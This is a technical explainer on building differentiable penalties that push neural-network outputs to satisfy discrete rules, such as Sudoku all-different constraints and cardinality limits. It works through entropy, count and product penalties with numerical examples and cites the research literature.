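# Enforcing logical and combinatorial constraints in neural networks with differentiable penalties

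## Discrete rules, soft outputs and what a penalty has to do

A differentiable penalty is a term that engineers add to a neural network's training loss so that its outputs obey a discrete rule. Such rules arise wherever an output is a set of choices. For example, a Sudoku row cannot repeat a digit, neighbouring regions of a map need different colours, and a nurse can work only one shift a day. A network learns by gradient descent, in which the training program computes how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, a number that measures how bad the output is, and then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. A rule that is either true or false of an output provides no such direction, so the penalty replaces it with a smooth function.

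A hard constraint is a rule that an output either satisfies or violates, and no gain in accuracy can make up for a violation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, distinguish such requirements from quantities that one merely wants to be small. Hard constraints also tend to interlock. Chen, Ament and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reasoning Networks*, point out that satisfying one constraint while neglecting the others can make the others unsatisfiable, and that a single wrong digit can ruin a whole Sudoku. If a network fills each cell of a 16-cell grid correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets only about 85% of grids entirely right.

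### Why a rule gives no gradient

Chen and colleagues used a 4×4 Sudoku with handwritten digits, in which each row, column and 2×2 corner box must contain each digit from 1 to 4 once. For each cell, the network computes one score per digit, such as 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. The obvious way to fill the cell is to take the digit with the highest score (argmax), which here is 1. If the second score rises from 0 to 0.1, the cell still holds a 1, so the same rules are satisfied as before and the derivative of rule satisfaction with respect to that score is zero. The choice changes only at a tie between two scores, where it jumps. In *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023) work through the same problem for a coin flip and find that the derivative is zero almost everywhere, which rules out learning by gradients.

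Keeping the probabilities and postponing the choice avoids this problem. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, which turns the four scores into 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. When the second score rises to 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.69, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10. The change is small but not zero, which is enough for gradient descent to work.

A list like this, of non-negative numbers that sum to one, is a categorical output. If all the probability is on a single value, as in (1, 0, 0, 0), the output is one-hot and amounts to a definite choice. The possible categorical outputs fill a shape called the simplex (a triangle for three values), whose corners are the one-hot outputs. Softmax can come arbitrarily close to a corner but, as Niculae and colleagues note, never reaches it, because an exponential is never zero. A last step, called decoding,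 is therefore always needed to turn a trained network's soft output into a discrete one.

Entropy measures how far an output is from a definite choice. It is defined as H(P) = −Σ p log p, using natural logarithms and counting 0 log 0 as 0. Entropy is 0 for the one-hot output (1, 0, 0, 0), 0.17 for (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), 0.94 for (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for the uniform output (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is the maximum for four options.

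When outputs are probabilities instead of choices, the rule has to be written as a formula that accepts probabilities. One example is the rule that cells 1 and 2 hold different digits. For one-hot outputs, we can multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is 1 if the digits agree and 0 if they differ. The same formula also works on probabilities, and extending it from discrete choices to continuous quantities is called a relaxation. *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) requires a relaxation to agree with the original function on all discrete inputs, as this one does. If both cells are at (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), the sum is 0.52, the probability that two independent draws give the same digit. If the second cell moves to (0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10), the sum falls to 0.16.

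That sum can serve as a penalty, a differentiable term in the loss that is meant to be smallest when the constraint holds. The training program multiplies it by a penalty weight and adds it to the rest of the loss. Suppose one setting of the network has a task loss of 0.30 and a penalty of 0.52, and another has a task loss of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.16. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.352 and 0.516, so training favours the first setting, which breaks the rule more. With a weight of 1, the totals are 0.82 and 0.66, so training favours the second. Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed weights because a weighted sum lets training violate a requirement in exchange for a lower task loss.

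### One row as a table of probabilities

A row of the 4×4 Sudoku has four cells, each with a categorical output over four digits, so the row is a 4×4 table of probabilities. It must satisfy an all-different constraint, meaning that no two cells may take the same value. Four such tables are enough to show most of the faults a penalty can have. In the following overview, each bracket lists the probabilities of the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order.

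| | Valid | Uniform | Constant | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Cell 2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Cell 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Cell 4 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Digits | 2 4 1 3 | undecided | 1 1 1 1 | 2 4 1 4 |
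| Digit totals | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 2) |
| Entropy of each cell | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

The valid table is a permutation, meaning that every digit occurs once, and there are 24 such tables. The constant table also assigns a single digit to each cell, but it breaks the rule as badly as possible. The duplicate table nearly satisfies the rule, with two 4s and no 3. The digit totals add up the probability of each digit over the four cells, which gives the expected number of times that digit occurs in the row. The uniform table has the same totals as the valid one, but it is a poor answer because drawing a digit for each cell independently from it gives a valid row in 24 cases out of 256, or 9.4% of the time.

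A table of this form holds a separate distribution for each cell but no information about which digits can appear together. Suppose the valid rows 1 2 3 4 and 2 1 4 3 fit an input equally well. Averaging them gives cells 1 and 2 an even chance of being 1 or 2, and cells 3 and 4 an even chance of being 3 or 4. Drawing each cell independently from these distributions produces a valid row only a quarter of the time.

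### Three tests for a penalty

Whether a penalty is any use for a hard constraint depends on three properties.

1. Every valid discrete output puts the penalty at its minimum.
2. Every invalid discrete output puts it above that minimum.
3. It has no interior zeros. An interior zero is a soft, undecided output at which the penalty is already at its minimum although no discrete solution has been chosen.

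These requirements all appear in the literature, but seldom together. In *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization*, Bu, Jo and colleagues (2024) require a function that is zero on valid discrete outputs and at least 1 on invalid ones, so that its expected value is at least the probability of a violation. They also want the relaxed objective to have the same minimisers as the discrete one, which rules out interior zeros. Many penalties in use correctly separate valid from invalid discrete outputs but still have interior zeros.

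In *Self-Supervised Transformers as Iterative Solution Improvers for Constraint Satisfaction*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ConsFormer, a network that improves a candidate solution step by step, on penalties meant to be zero if and only if the constraint is true. When there are as many cells as digits, their all-different penalty adds up the distance of each digit total from 1. The valid table gets 0, the constant table 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the duplicate table 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Every invalid discrete row gets a positive penalty, because a row in which every digit total is 1 is a permutation. But the uniform table also gets 0. Xu and colleagues square the penalty in training, and the square has a gradient of exactly zero there, so gradient descent that starts from the uniform table doesn't move. This flaw probably does less harm in ConsFormer than it would elsewhere, since the last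 layer uses Gumbel-softmax, a noisy version of softmax that can push outputs close to one-hot.

The penalty in ConsFormer is convex, which means that its value halfway between two outputs is never more than the average of its values at the two. It is at its minimum on any two different valid rows, so it must also be at its minimum halfway between them, and the halfway point is a soft output. For the same reason, any convex penalty that puts all valid outputs at its minimum has interior zeros whenever the rule permits at least two solutions. This fault is common because penalties that compare a sum of probabilities with a permitted number are typically convex, and they are popular because they are easy to write down.

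Removing interior zeros therefore means giving up convexity and accepting the local minima that may come with a non-convex loss. One way to do this is to sum the product formula for two cells over the six pairs of cells in the row. The sum is 0 for the valid table, 1.5 for the uniform one, 6 for the constant one and 1 for the duplicate. In a row of four cells and four digits it has no interior zeros, because it vanishes only if no two cells share a possible digit, which requires each cell to have exactly one. The gradient with respect to the scores is still zero at the exact uniform table, because the four digits are interchangeable there. However, the uniform table is now a saddle point and no longer a minimum, so some small disturbances lower the penalty. Entropy penalties, which act on the uncertainty within each cell, are another non-convex option.

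Some interior zeros are harmless. Xu and colleagues apply the product formula to graph colouring, where neighbouring nodes must differ in colour. With three colours, a node at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and its neighbour at (0, 0, 1) have a penalty of zero. The first node is undecided, but either of its two possible colours satisfies the rule. An interior zero is harmful when decoding it can produce a violation, as with the uniform row. Harmful zeros also occur outside textbook examples. Ichikawa (2023), in *Controlling Continuous Relaxation for Combinatorial Optimization*, reports that a well-known solver based on graph neural networks often outputs values near ½ for variables that must be 0 or 1, so rounding sets them more or less arbitrarily.

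### Solving one instance and training for many

Researchers use penalties in two different ways, and published success rates are easy to misread unless the reader knows which one was used. An instance here is a single problem, such as one puzzle, graph or schedule.

In per-instance optimisation, the program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the instance that needs an answer. The network is used only to search for a solution to that instance. Bu and colleagues mention that one can also drop the network and optimise the table of probabilities directly. The alternative to per-instance optimisation, and what most people mean by a trained model, is to train the network once, lowering the average loss over a collection of instances, and then apply it to new ones.

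Chen and colleagues use a form of search. Their system spent two hours searching for answers to 10,000 overlapping Sudokus, which they list as solving time. One of the supervised networks in the same comparison needed seven hours of training and then two minutes for the test. Because the search needs no labelled solutions and answers can be checked, they could also run it again on any puzzles that remained unsolved. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, trained their network, ConsFormer, on 9,000 Sudokus and tested it on others. It solved all the test puzzles that resembled the training set, and 77.74% of a harder set with fewer given digits, after 10,000 improvement steps on each.

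Ichikawa stresses that, for a network trained once, a low average penalty in training does not guarantee a good result on a particular new instance, even one from the same source as the training data. Training can also account for surprisingly little of a reported result. Bu and colleagues tested CardNN, a network for choosing a fixed number of items, with and without further optimisation on the test instances. On one set of random coverage problems, where a higher score is better, one version scored 44,737 with the extra optimisation and 37,010 without it, compared with 36,875 for random search.

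*Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Needs Meta-Learning* (2023) proposes a compromise in which training searches for a good starting point, and a short round of optimisation then adapts it to each new instance.

### The order of the work

For either use, the work goes through the same steps.

1. Write a penalty for each kind of rule: one value per cell, all values different, a limit on how many components are on, a logical formula that must be true.
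2. Set the penalty weight.
3. Decode the soft outputs into discrete ones. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, warn that rounding brings back the risk of violations, however well the relaxation guided the training.
4. Check the original rule, and not the penalty, on the decoded output. The figure to report is the solve rate, the share of instances whose decoded output satisfies every constraint at once. For a Sudoku this check is cheap even where finding the solution is hard.
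5. Check whether the outputs that obey the rules are also correct. The row 2 4 1 3 is valid, and it is still wrong if the picture shows 2 4 3 1.
6. If even rare violations are unacceptable, build the constraint into the network or pass the problem to an exact solver.

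## Penalties for exactly one value and for all-different values

In a Sudoku row, each cell holds exactly one digit and no two cells hold the same digit. Chen and colleagues use entropy for both rules. Training lowers the entropy of each cell's predicted distribution over digits, so that the cell settles on one digit, and raises the entropy of the average of these distributions across the row, so that the cells take different digits.

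### An entropy for each cell and an entropy for the group

Suppose each cell has one on/off variable for every digit it might hold. The one-value rule requires exactly one of these variables to be on. Softmax already makes the probabilities in a cell sum to one, so the penalty only has to push each probability to 0 or 1. Lowering H(Pᵢ), the entropy of cell i's output Pᵢ, does this because only a one-hot output has zero entropy.

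The entropy penalty favors whichever digit is already most probable in a cell, whether or not it is correct. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of digit j in cell i, the derivative of the entropy H(Pᵢ) with respect to the score of j is −Pᵢⱼ (log Pᵢⱼ + H(Pᵢ)). Gradient descent raises the score of every digit whose probability is above e^(−H(Pᵢ)) and lowers the scores of those below it. At (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), the entropy is 0.94 and the threshold is 0.39, so the 0.70 grows and the three 0.10s shrink.

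In the handwritten puzzles of Chen and colleagues, each image shows two overlapping digits, one from 1 to 4 and one from 5 to 8. The network therefore outputs two lists of probabilities per cell, and both get an entropy penalty. A second network redraws the image by averaging pictures of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Without an entropy penalty, a blend of several digits could account for the image.

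For the all-different rule, take a group of n cells, such as a row, and average their outputs into a single distribution P̄. The entry for value j is the digit total of j divided by n. If every digit occurs equally often, P̄ is uniform and its entropy is as large as possible, so the penalty is −H(P̄). For one group, the two parts add up to

penalty = cell weight × Σᵢ H(Pᵢ) − group weight × H(P̄).

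For 9×9 puzzles, the loss in *CLR-DRNets* (Bai, Chen and Gomes, 2021) has 81 cell entropies with a weight of 0.01 and 27 group entropies (nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks) with a weight of 1.0. *Deep Reasoning Networks for Unsupervised Pattern De-mixing with Constraint Reasoning* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the original work, starts with the same two weights on 4×4 grids and adjusts them during training.

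The group entropies enter the loss with a minus sign, so a perfect 9×9 grid has a loss of −27 log 9, or about −59.3. The group term is easier to read as a shortfall, log n − H(P̄), which has a minimum of zero. This only adds a constant to the loss, so the gradients stay the same.

### Why the two optima together give a permutation

Chen and colleagues observe that a table with zero entropy in every cell and maximum entropy in every group is a valid Sudoku. The proof for one group of n cells and n values is short.

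The first ingredient is that H(P̄) never exceeds log n and reaches it only if P̄ is uniform. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. Summing over the values with non-zero probability,

H(P̄) − log n = Σⱼ P̄ⱼ log(1/(nP̄ⱼ)) ≤ Σⱼ P̄ⱼ (1/(nP̄ⱼ) − 1) = m/n − 1 ≤ 0,

where m is the number of values that have non-zero probability. For both inequalities to be equalities, all n values must occur and each must have P̄ⱼ = 1/n.

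Suppose a row reaches both optima. Zero cell entropies mean each cell puts all its probability on a single value, so each digit total counts the cells with that digit. A uniform average means every total is 1, so each digit appears exactly once and the row is a permutation. Conversely, a permutation has one-hot cells and a uniform average, so it reaches both optima.

The same tables minimize both terms, so the permutations are the only global minima for any positive weights. The penalty therefore passes all three tests from the previous section. The weights still affect how easily training reaches a minimum and how large the penalty is relative to the rest of the loss.

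Neither term enforces all-different values on its own. The constant row 1 1 1 1 has zero entropy in every cell but repeats one value, and the uniform table has a uniform average but gives no cell a definite value.

The entropy pair also takes little compute, since it needs only one logarithm for each probability in the table and one for each entry of the average. The 2020 version gives this as a reason for not using semantic loss, a penalty based on logical formulas, which has to enumerate the assignments that satisfy the rule. A group of four cells has 24 such assignments, and a group of nine has 362,880.

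### What each mistake costs

The four tables from the previous section have the following entropies.

| | Valid | Uniform | Constant | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of cell entropies | 0 | 5.545 | 0 | 0 |
| Average P̄ | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, 0, ½) |
| Entropy of the average | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.040 |
| Shortfall from log 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.347 |

The uniform table fully satisfies the all-different term, with a group entropy of log 4 = 1.386. Only its cell entropies distinguish it from a valid row.

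When every cell in a row is one-hot and value j occurs cⱼ times, the shortfall is (1/n) Σⱼ cⱼ log cⱼ. Values that occur once or not at all add nothing, so a single duplicate gives a shortfall of (2/n) log 2. In a row of four, the shortfall is 0.693 for two pairs, 0.824 for three of a kind, and the maximum of log 4 for a constant row.

A single duplicate incurs the smallest penalty of any mistake, and this penalty falls from 0.347 in a group of four cells to 0.154 for nine and 0.087 for sixteen. The penalty is computed from the average of the cells, so one wrong cell counts for less in a larger group. A group weight that suits a 4×4 puzzle therefore penalizes each mistake less in a 9×9 one.

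Overlapping groups partly compensate for this. Changing one digit in a solved 9×9 grid creates a duplicate in its row, column and block, for a total penalty of 3 × 0.154 = 0.462. With the weights used by Bai and colleagues, a completely undecided grid, with all 81 cells uniform, has a penalty of 81 × log 9 × 0.01 = 1.78. This is slightly less than the penalty for four changed digits that share no row, column or block.

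### The Jensen–Shannon reading

The entropy pair is closely related to a standard measure of how much several distributions differ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a page of software documentation, defines it for any number of distributions with given weights. With equal weights it is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

JSD(P₁, …, Pₙ) = H(P̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(Pᵢ).

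Maximising this divergence is the same as minimising the entropy pair with a cell weight of exactly 1/n times the group weight.

The divergence is at most log n. It equals the average over the n cells of Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/P̄ⱼ). Because the average P̄ⱼ includes the contribution Pᵢⱼ/n from cell i, the ratio Pᵢⱼ/P̄ⱼ cannot exceed n, so its logarithm cannot exceed log n. The ratio equals n only if every other cell assigns zero probability to value j. The divergence therefore reaches log n exactly when the cells have disjoint supports, meaning that no two cells assign non-zero probability to the same value.

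With n cells and n values, this gives the permutation result again. Each cell must have at least one value that no other cell has, and there are only n values, so each cell has exactly one.

When there are more values than cells, the outputs can have disjoint supports even if a cell spreads its probability over several values. For example, if two cells can each take one of three values, the outputs (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reach the maximum of log 2, although the first cell has no single value. As in the graph-colouring example in the previous section, this is harmless for the all-different rule.

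The original entropy pair has a worse problem in this case. Xu and colleagues, for example, schedule ten nurses for nine slots a day. A valid day uses nine of the ten nurses once each, so its group entropy is log 9 = 2.197, below the maximum of log 10 = 2.303. The cell and group entropies therefore cannot both be optimal. If one slot moves a little of its probability to the unused nurse, the group entropy rises by exactly 1/n of the increase in that slot's own entropy, where n is the number of slots. The move lowers the penalty whenever the cell weight is less than 1/n of the group weight. With a group weight of 1.0, that threshold is 0.111, so a cell weight of 0.01 means valid schedules are not local minima.

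A simple remedy is to use max(0, log n − H(P̄)) as the group term, which removes the reward for group entropy above log n. When every cell is one-hot, the group entropy reaches log n only if all the values differ, so the penalty is again zero exactly when the output is valid.

### Undecided rows and the size of the cell weight

The gradient of the entropy pair is zero at the uniform table, even though the table is not a minimum. Each cell entropy and the group entropy are at their maximum there, so a small change in any score has no first-order effect on them.

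Whether the penalty rises or falls from the uniform table depends on the direction of the change. If cell 1 moves to (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25) and cell 2 to (0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25), the average stays uniform and each of the two cells loses 0.010 of entropy, so the penalty falls. If all four cells move to (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25) instead, the group entropy also falls by 0.010. With weights of 0.01 for cells and 1.0 for the group, the lower group entropy adds 0.0101 to the penalty and the lower cell entropies subtract only 0.0004, so the penalty rises. The uniform table is therefore a saddle point.

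Random starting parameters and differences between the inputs usually push training off this point, but the penalty decreases only gradually near it. The opposite moves of cells 1 and 2 lower the penalty by only 0.0002.

A more awkward case is a row in which two cells are split evenly between the same two values:

- cell 1: (½, ½, 0, 0)
- cell 2: (½, ½, 0, 0)
- cell 3: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- cell 4: (0, 0, 0, 1)

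The digit totals are all 1, so the group term is zero. The only penalty is the cell weight times the entropy of the two undecided cells, which is 2 log 2. At a cell weight of 0.01, this penalty is 0.014 for a row of any length. In a 9×9 puzzle, the penalty for an actual duplicate is 0.154, eleven times as much.

Decoding can turn two undecided cells, which have the lower penalty, into a duplicate, which has the higher one. If two cells in a row of nine are both at (0.51, 0.49, 0, …), the penalty is still about 0.014, but taking the largest entry puts a 1 in both. Any other loss term that falls by more than 0.014 when the cells stay undecided will outweigh the penalty.

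Raising the cell weight makes discrete mistakes harder to undo. In the duplicate row 2 4 1 4, moving 1% of the last cell's probability from 4 to the missing digit 3 raises the cell's entropy by 0.056 and the group entropy by 0.016. With a group weight of 1.0 and a cell weight of 0.01, the penalty falls by 0.015, so training can start to repair the row. With a cell weight of 0.5, the penalty rises by 0.012, and this row is a local minimum.

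The threshold is again a cell weight of 1/n times the group weight, which is 0.25 for four cells and 0.111 for nine. Above it, every invalid row of one-hot cells is a local minimum of the penalty. At or below it, small moves towards a missing digit lower the penalty, although softmax makes them slow because the gradient with respect to a score shrinks along with the probability. Bai and colleagues use weights far below the threshold, so mistakes can still be corrected, but indecision adds little to the penalty. At the threshold, where the two terms together become the Jensen–Shannon divergence, an even split has a penalty of (2/n) log 2, the same as a duplicate.

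These thresholds apply to a single group. In Sudoku, each cell belongs to three groups, and a digit missing from a cell's row may already be present in its column.

### Counting digits and multiplying probabilities

ConsFormer enforces all-different constraints without entropy. When there are as many values as cells, its penalty is the count penalty from the previous section, Σⱼ |1 − Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ|. This penalty is zero on every table whose rows and columns all sum to one, including the uniform table and the even split.

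The "zero if and only if true" property that Xu and colleagues want from their penalties therefore holds for one-hot outputs but not for soft ones. In one of their numerical examples, two cells are at (0.9, 0.1, 0) and a third is at (0, 0, 1), which gives totals of 1.8, 0.2 and 1 and a penalty of 1.6. If we replace 0.9 by p and 0.1 by 1 − p, with p at least ½, the penalty becomes 4p − 2, which falls to zero as p decreases to ½. Training can therefore remove the penalty by making both cells less certain, without giving them different values.

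The equivalence does hold for outputs close enough to one-hot, meaning that the largest probability in each cell is more than one half. If two cells had the same most likely value, that value's probabilities would sum to more than 1 across the row, and the penalty could not be zero. A penalty of zero therefore guarantees that taking the most likely value in each cell gives a valid row. An entropy below log 2 ≈ 0.693 in each cell ensures this condition, because the entropy of an output is never less than −log of its largest probability. The Gumbel-softmax in ConsFormer's last layer probably keeps most outputs in this range.

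When there are more values than cells, some totals have to be 0. Writing sⱼ for the total of value j, Xu and colleagues then use

Σⱼ [max(0, sⱼ − 1) + sⱼ |1 − sⱼ|].

The first part penalises values that occur more than once, and the second pushes every total towards 0 or 1. For two cells at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.7, 0.3, 0), the totals are 1.3, 0.7 and 0, and the penalty is 0.3 + 0.39 + 0.21 = 0.9. The penalty is zero if both cells are at (½, ½, 0), even though independent draws from them clash half the time, but it is 0.5 for (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which can never clash.

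Count penalties work better when something else makes the outputs definite. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) uses a squared version for 9×9 Sudoku, averaging (sⱼ − 1)² over nine digits and 27 groups. One wrong digit in a solved grid makes six totals wrong by 1, for a penalty of 6/243, or about 0.025. A uniform grid has zero penalty, but the loss also includes the cross-entropy with the known solution, which is the average over empty cells of −log of the correct digit's probability. This term is zero only if the correct digit has probability 1 in every empty cell. Unlike the entropy pair, it requires solved puzzles.

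For the rule that two cells must differ, ConsFormer uses the product formula from the previous section, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Pₖⱼ. Besides graph colouring, Xu and colleagues apply it to nurses who must not work the last shift of one day and the first of the next. Summed over all pairs in a group of n cells and n values, the formula splits into two familiar parts:

Σ over pairs of Pᵢ·Pₖ = ½ Σⱼ (sⱼ − 1)² + ½ Σᵢ (1 − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ²).

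The first part is a squared count penalty. The second sums, over all cells, the probability that two independent draws from the same cell differ. Like entropy, that probability is zero only for a one-hot cell. The product formula therefore has the same structure as the entropy pair, with the relative weight of its two parts already fixed. The identity also avoids looping over the 36 pairs in each group of nine.

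The penalty's gradient shows why training doesn't stall on most tables in which each value's probabilities sum to 1. The derivative with respect to Pᵢⱼ is the sum of the other cells' probabilities for value j. In these tables it equals 1 − Pᵢⱼ, which is smallest for the most probable value in cell i, so training shifts more of the cell's probability to that value. The exceptions are saddle points, where the probability in each undecided cell is split evenly, as in the uniform table.

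The overview below compares the penalties for a row of four. The entropy penalties use the shortfall, so a valid row scores zero in every line.

| | Uniform | Duplicate | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy pair, cell weight 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.347 | 0.014 |
| Entropy pair, cell weight 0.25 (Jensen–Shannon) | 1.386 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Count penalty | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of products | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
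| Chance that independent draws break the rule | 0.906 | 1 | 0.5 |

The sum of products is the expected number of clashing pairs if we draw each cell's value independently, so it is never less than the probability of a violation. The other three penalties lack this guarantee. The sum of products is therefore a good default for an all-different group whose outputs may stay soft. The count penalty is adequate if labels or the last layer make the cells nearly one-hot.

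### Overlapping groups and a solver from 2012

Seven years before Deep Reasoning Networks, *Entropy Minimization for Solving Sudoku* (Gunther and Moon, 2012) solved puzzles by lowering entropy without a neural network. It represents a 9×9 grid with 729 probabilities, one for each digit in each cell, and constrains their sums exactly rather than through a penalty. 324 linear equations require the probabilities in each cell to sum to one, as must the probabilities of each digit across every row, column and block. Further equations fix the clues.

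Any table that satisfies these equations has a count penalty of zero, so their experiment also shows how often a table with zero penalty rounds to the correct solution. They generated 1,000 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels, found one table per puzzle that satisfied all the equations, and rounded it. Rounding gave the correct solution for all the easy puzzles, 795 of the medium ones, 250 of the hard ones and 42 of those rated "evil". Each of the remaining puzzles has at least one interior zero, which is a soft table with the correct clues and totals that does not round to the solution. At the hardest level, 96% of puzzles have an interior zero, even though each has only one solution.

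For these puzzles, Gunther and Moon lower the summed entropy of the table while keeping every equation satisfied. Entropy is concave, so its minima lie at the corners of the permitted region. For a single group, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every table whose rows and columns sum to one is a weighted average of permutations. The corners are therefore the permutations, and every local minimum is a valid row.

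This no longer holds when groups overlap. Together, the equations for rows, columns, blocks and clues can produce corners where some probabilities are neither 0 nor 1. These corners are also local minima, because any move away from one makes some zero probability positive, and −p log p rises infinitely steeply as p leaves zero. A method that only goes downhill can therefore stop at a table that doesn't solve the puzzle.

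The solver first takes steps that lower the entropy, each of which is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. If it can descend no further and the rounded table is still not a solution, it returns to the table where that descent began. To escape, it takes a step in a direction of increasing entropy, which carries it over the peak to the other side of the region, and then descends again. Gunther and Moon allowed up to 15 steps in each direction. They report solving over 99% of puzzles at every level. None of the four variants they tried solved every puzzle, but at least one variant solved each puzzle.

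Bai and colleagues had a similar difficulty when training a neural network on the entropy pair. Reading digits is easier than completing a puzzle, so they warn that training can concentrate on the easy part of the loss and quickly settle in a local minimum. They therefore began with puzzles that had many clues, usually removed about five clues at a time, and continued optimising several saved versions of the network on any test puzzles still unsolved.

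For ordinary Sudoku, neither method matches exact search. Gunther and Moon measured about 1.3 milliseconds per hard or evil puzzle for Dancing Links, an algorithm that tries possibilities and backtracks whenever a rule fails. Dancing Links needs definite clues, but their own solver can also use clues that are probability distributions, such as a cell equally likely to hold 4, 6, 7 or 9. It completed one puzzle with such clues in two seconds and 16 iterations. A network that reads handwritten digits provides clues in this form.

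## Penalties for how many: cardinality and sparsity

A Sudoku row allows each digit once, but many rules set a different number. A company may have money for exactly five warehouses, and a sample made from three metals may contain at most three crystal structures. These are cardinality constraints. We can treat each variable as a switch that is independently on with probability pᵢ. Unlike the digits in a cell, several switches can be on at once, so their probabilities need not sum to one.

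### The plain count penalty

The simplest penalty for exactly k switches is |k − Σ pᵢ|, the gap between the required and expected numbers. Xu and colleagues use it in ConsFormer for the rule that exactly k variables take a given value. The equivalent for at most k switches is max(0, Σ pᵢ − k).

Suppose k = 2 and four switches are each at 0.5. The expected number of switches on is 2, so the penalty and the gradient of its square are both zero, as for the uniform Sudoku row. But if we draw each switch independently, only 6 of the 16 equally likely outcomes have exactly two on, so the rule holds 37.5% of the time. With 100 switches at 0.5 and k = 50, it holds 8% of the time. Any other undecided probabilities that sum to k are also interior zeros.

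Rounding can also give the wrong number. The probabilities (0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.47) sum to 2, but turning on every switch above 0.5 turns on three. In a single group, turning on the k most probable switches always gives the right number. As Bu and colleagues note, this makes the rule easy to enforce at the end, but training a network with it is hard. When a switch belongs to several groups, choosing the k most probable switches in one group can give the wrong number in another.

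### The expected distance from the allowed number

The plain penalty measures how far the average number is from k. Bu and colleagues instead measure how far the number is from k on average. If N is the number of switches that are on, and d(t) is the distance from t to the nearest allowed number, their penalty is

Σₜ Pr[N = t] · d(t).

N follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials whose probabilities may differ. The following values are for exactly two of four switches being on, when each is on with probability 0.5.

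| Number on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Distance from 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty is (2 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 2)/16 = 0.75. If at most two switches may be on, only the last two columns contribute, and the penalty is (4 + 2)/16 = 0.375. The allowed numbers need not be consecutive. If either all four switches or none must be on, the distances are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the penalty is 1.25.

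As Bu and colleagues require, the penalty is never less than the probability of a violation, which is 0.625 for a rule of exactly two on when four independent switches are each on with probability 0.5. The penalty is zero only if every outcome that can occur is allowed. With a rule for exactly k, it can be zero only when every switch is definitely on or definitely off, because a single undecided switch makes two different counts possible. With a rule for at most two, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) also has a penalty of zero, but this is harmless because no draw can turn on more than two switches.

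To compute Pr[N = t] directly, we would have to add up the probabilities of all sets of t switches, and 100 switches have about 10²⁹ sets of 50. Bu and colleagues avoid this with a discrete Fourier transform. Consider the product of the terms (1 − pⱼ + pⱼz) over all n switches. When we multiply it out, the coefficient of zᵗ is exactly Pr[N = t], since each way of taking pⱼz from t of the terms and 1 − pⱼ from the others corresponds to one set of switches. A polynomial of degree n is fixed by its values at n + 1 points. The method evaluates the product at n + 1 evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane and recovers the coefficients from those values:

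Pr[N = t] = 1/(n + 1) · Σₛ e^(−iωst) Πⱼ (1 − pⱼ + pⱼ e^(iωs)), with ω = 2π/(n + 1) and s = 0, …, n.

For four switches at 0.5 and t = 2, the complex parts cancel and the five terms of the sum are cos⁴(πs/5), which equal 1, 0.428, 0.009, 0.009 and 0.428. They add up to 1.875, and a fifth of that is 0.375, as expected. For 100 switches, the formula needs 101 products of 100 terms each. It consists only of sums and products, so standard software can compute the gradient.

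For exactly k switches, squaring the distance gives a penalty that needs no Fourier transform:

E[(N − k)²] = (Σ pᵢ − k)² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part is the squared count penalty, and the second is the variance of N, which is zero only if every switch is definitely on or off. The product formula for all-different groups splits the same way. The at-most-k constraint has no equally short formula.

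The following overview compares these penalties for the rule that exactly two of four switches are on.

| | All at 0.5 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | Two on | Three on | Four on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of a violation | 0.625 | 0.311 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected distance | 0.75 | 0.328 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected squared distance | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

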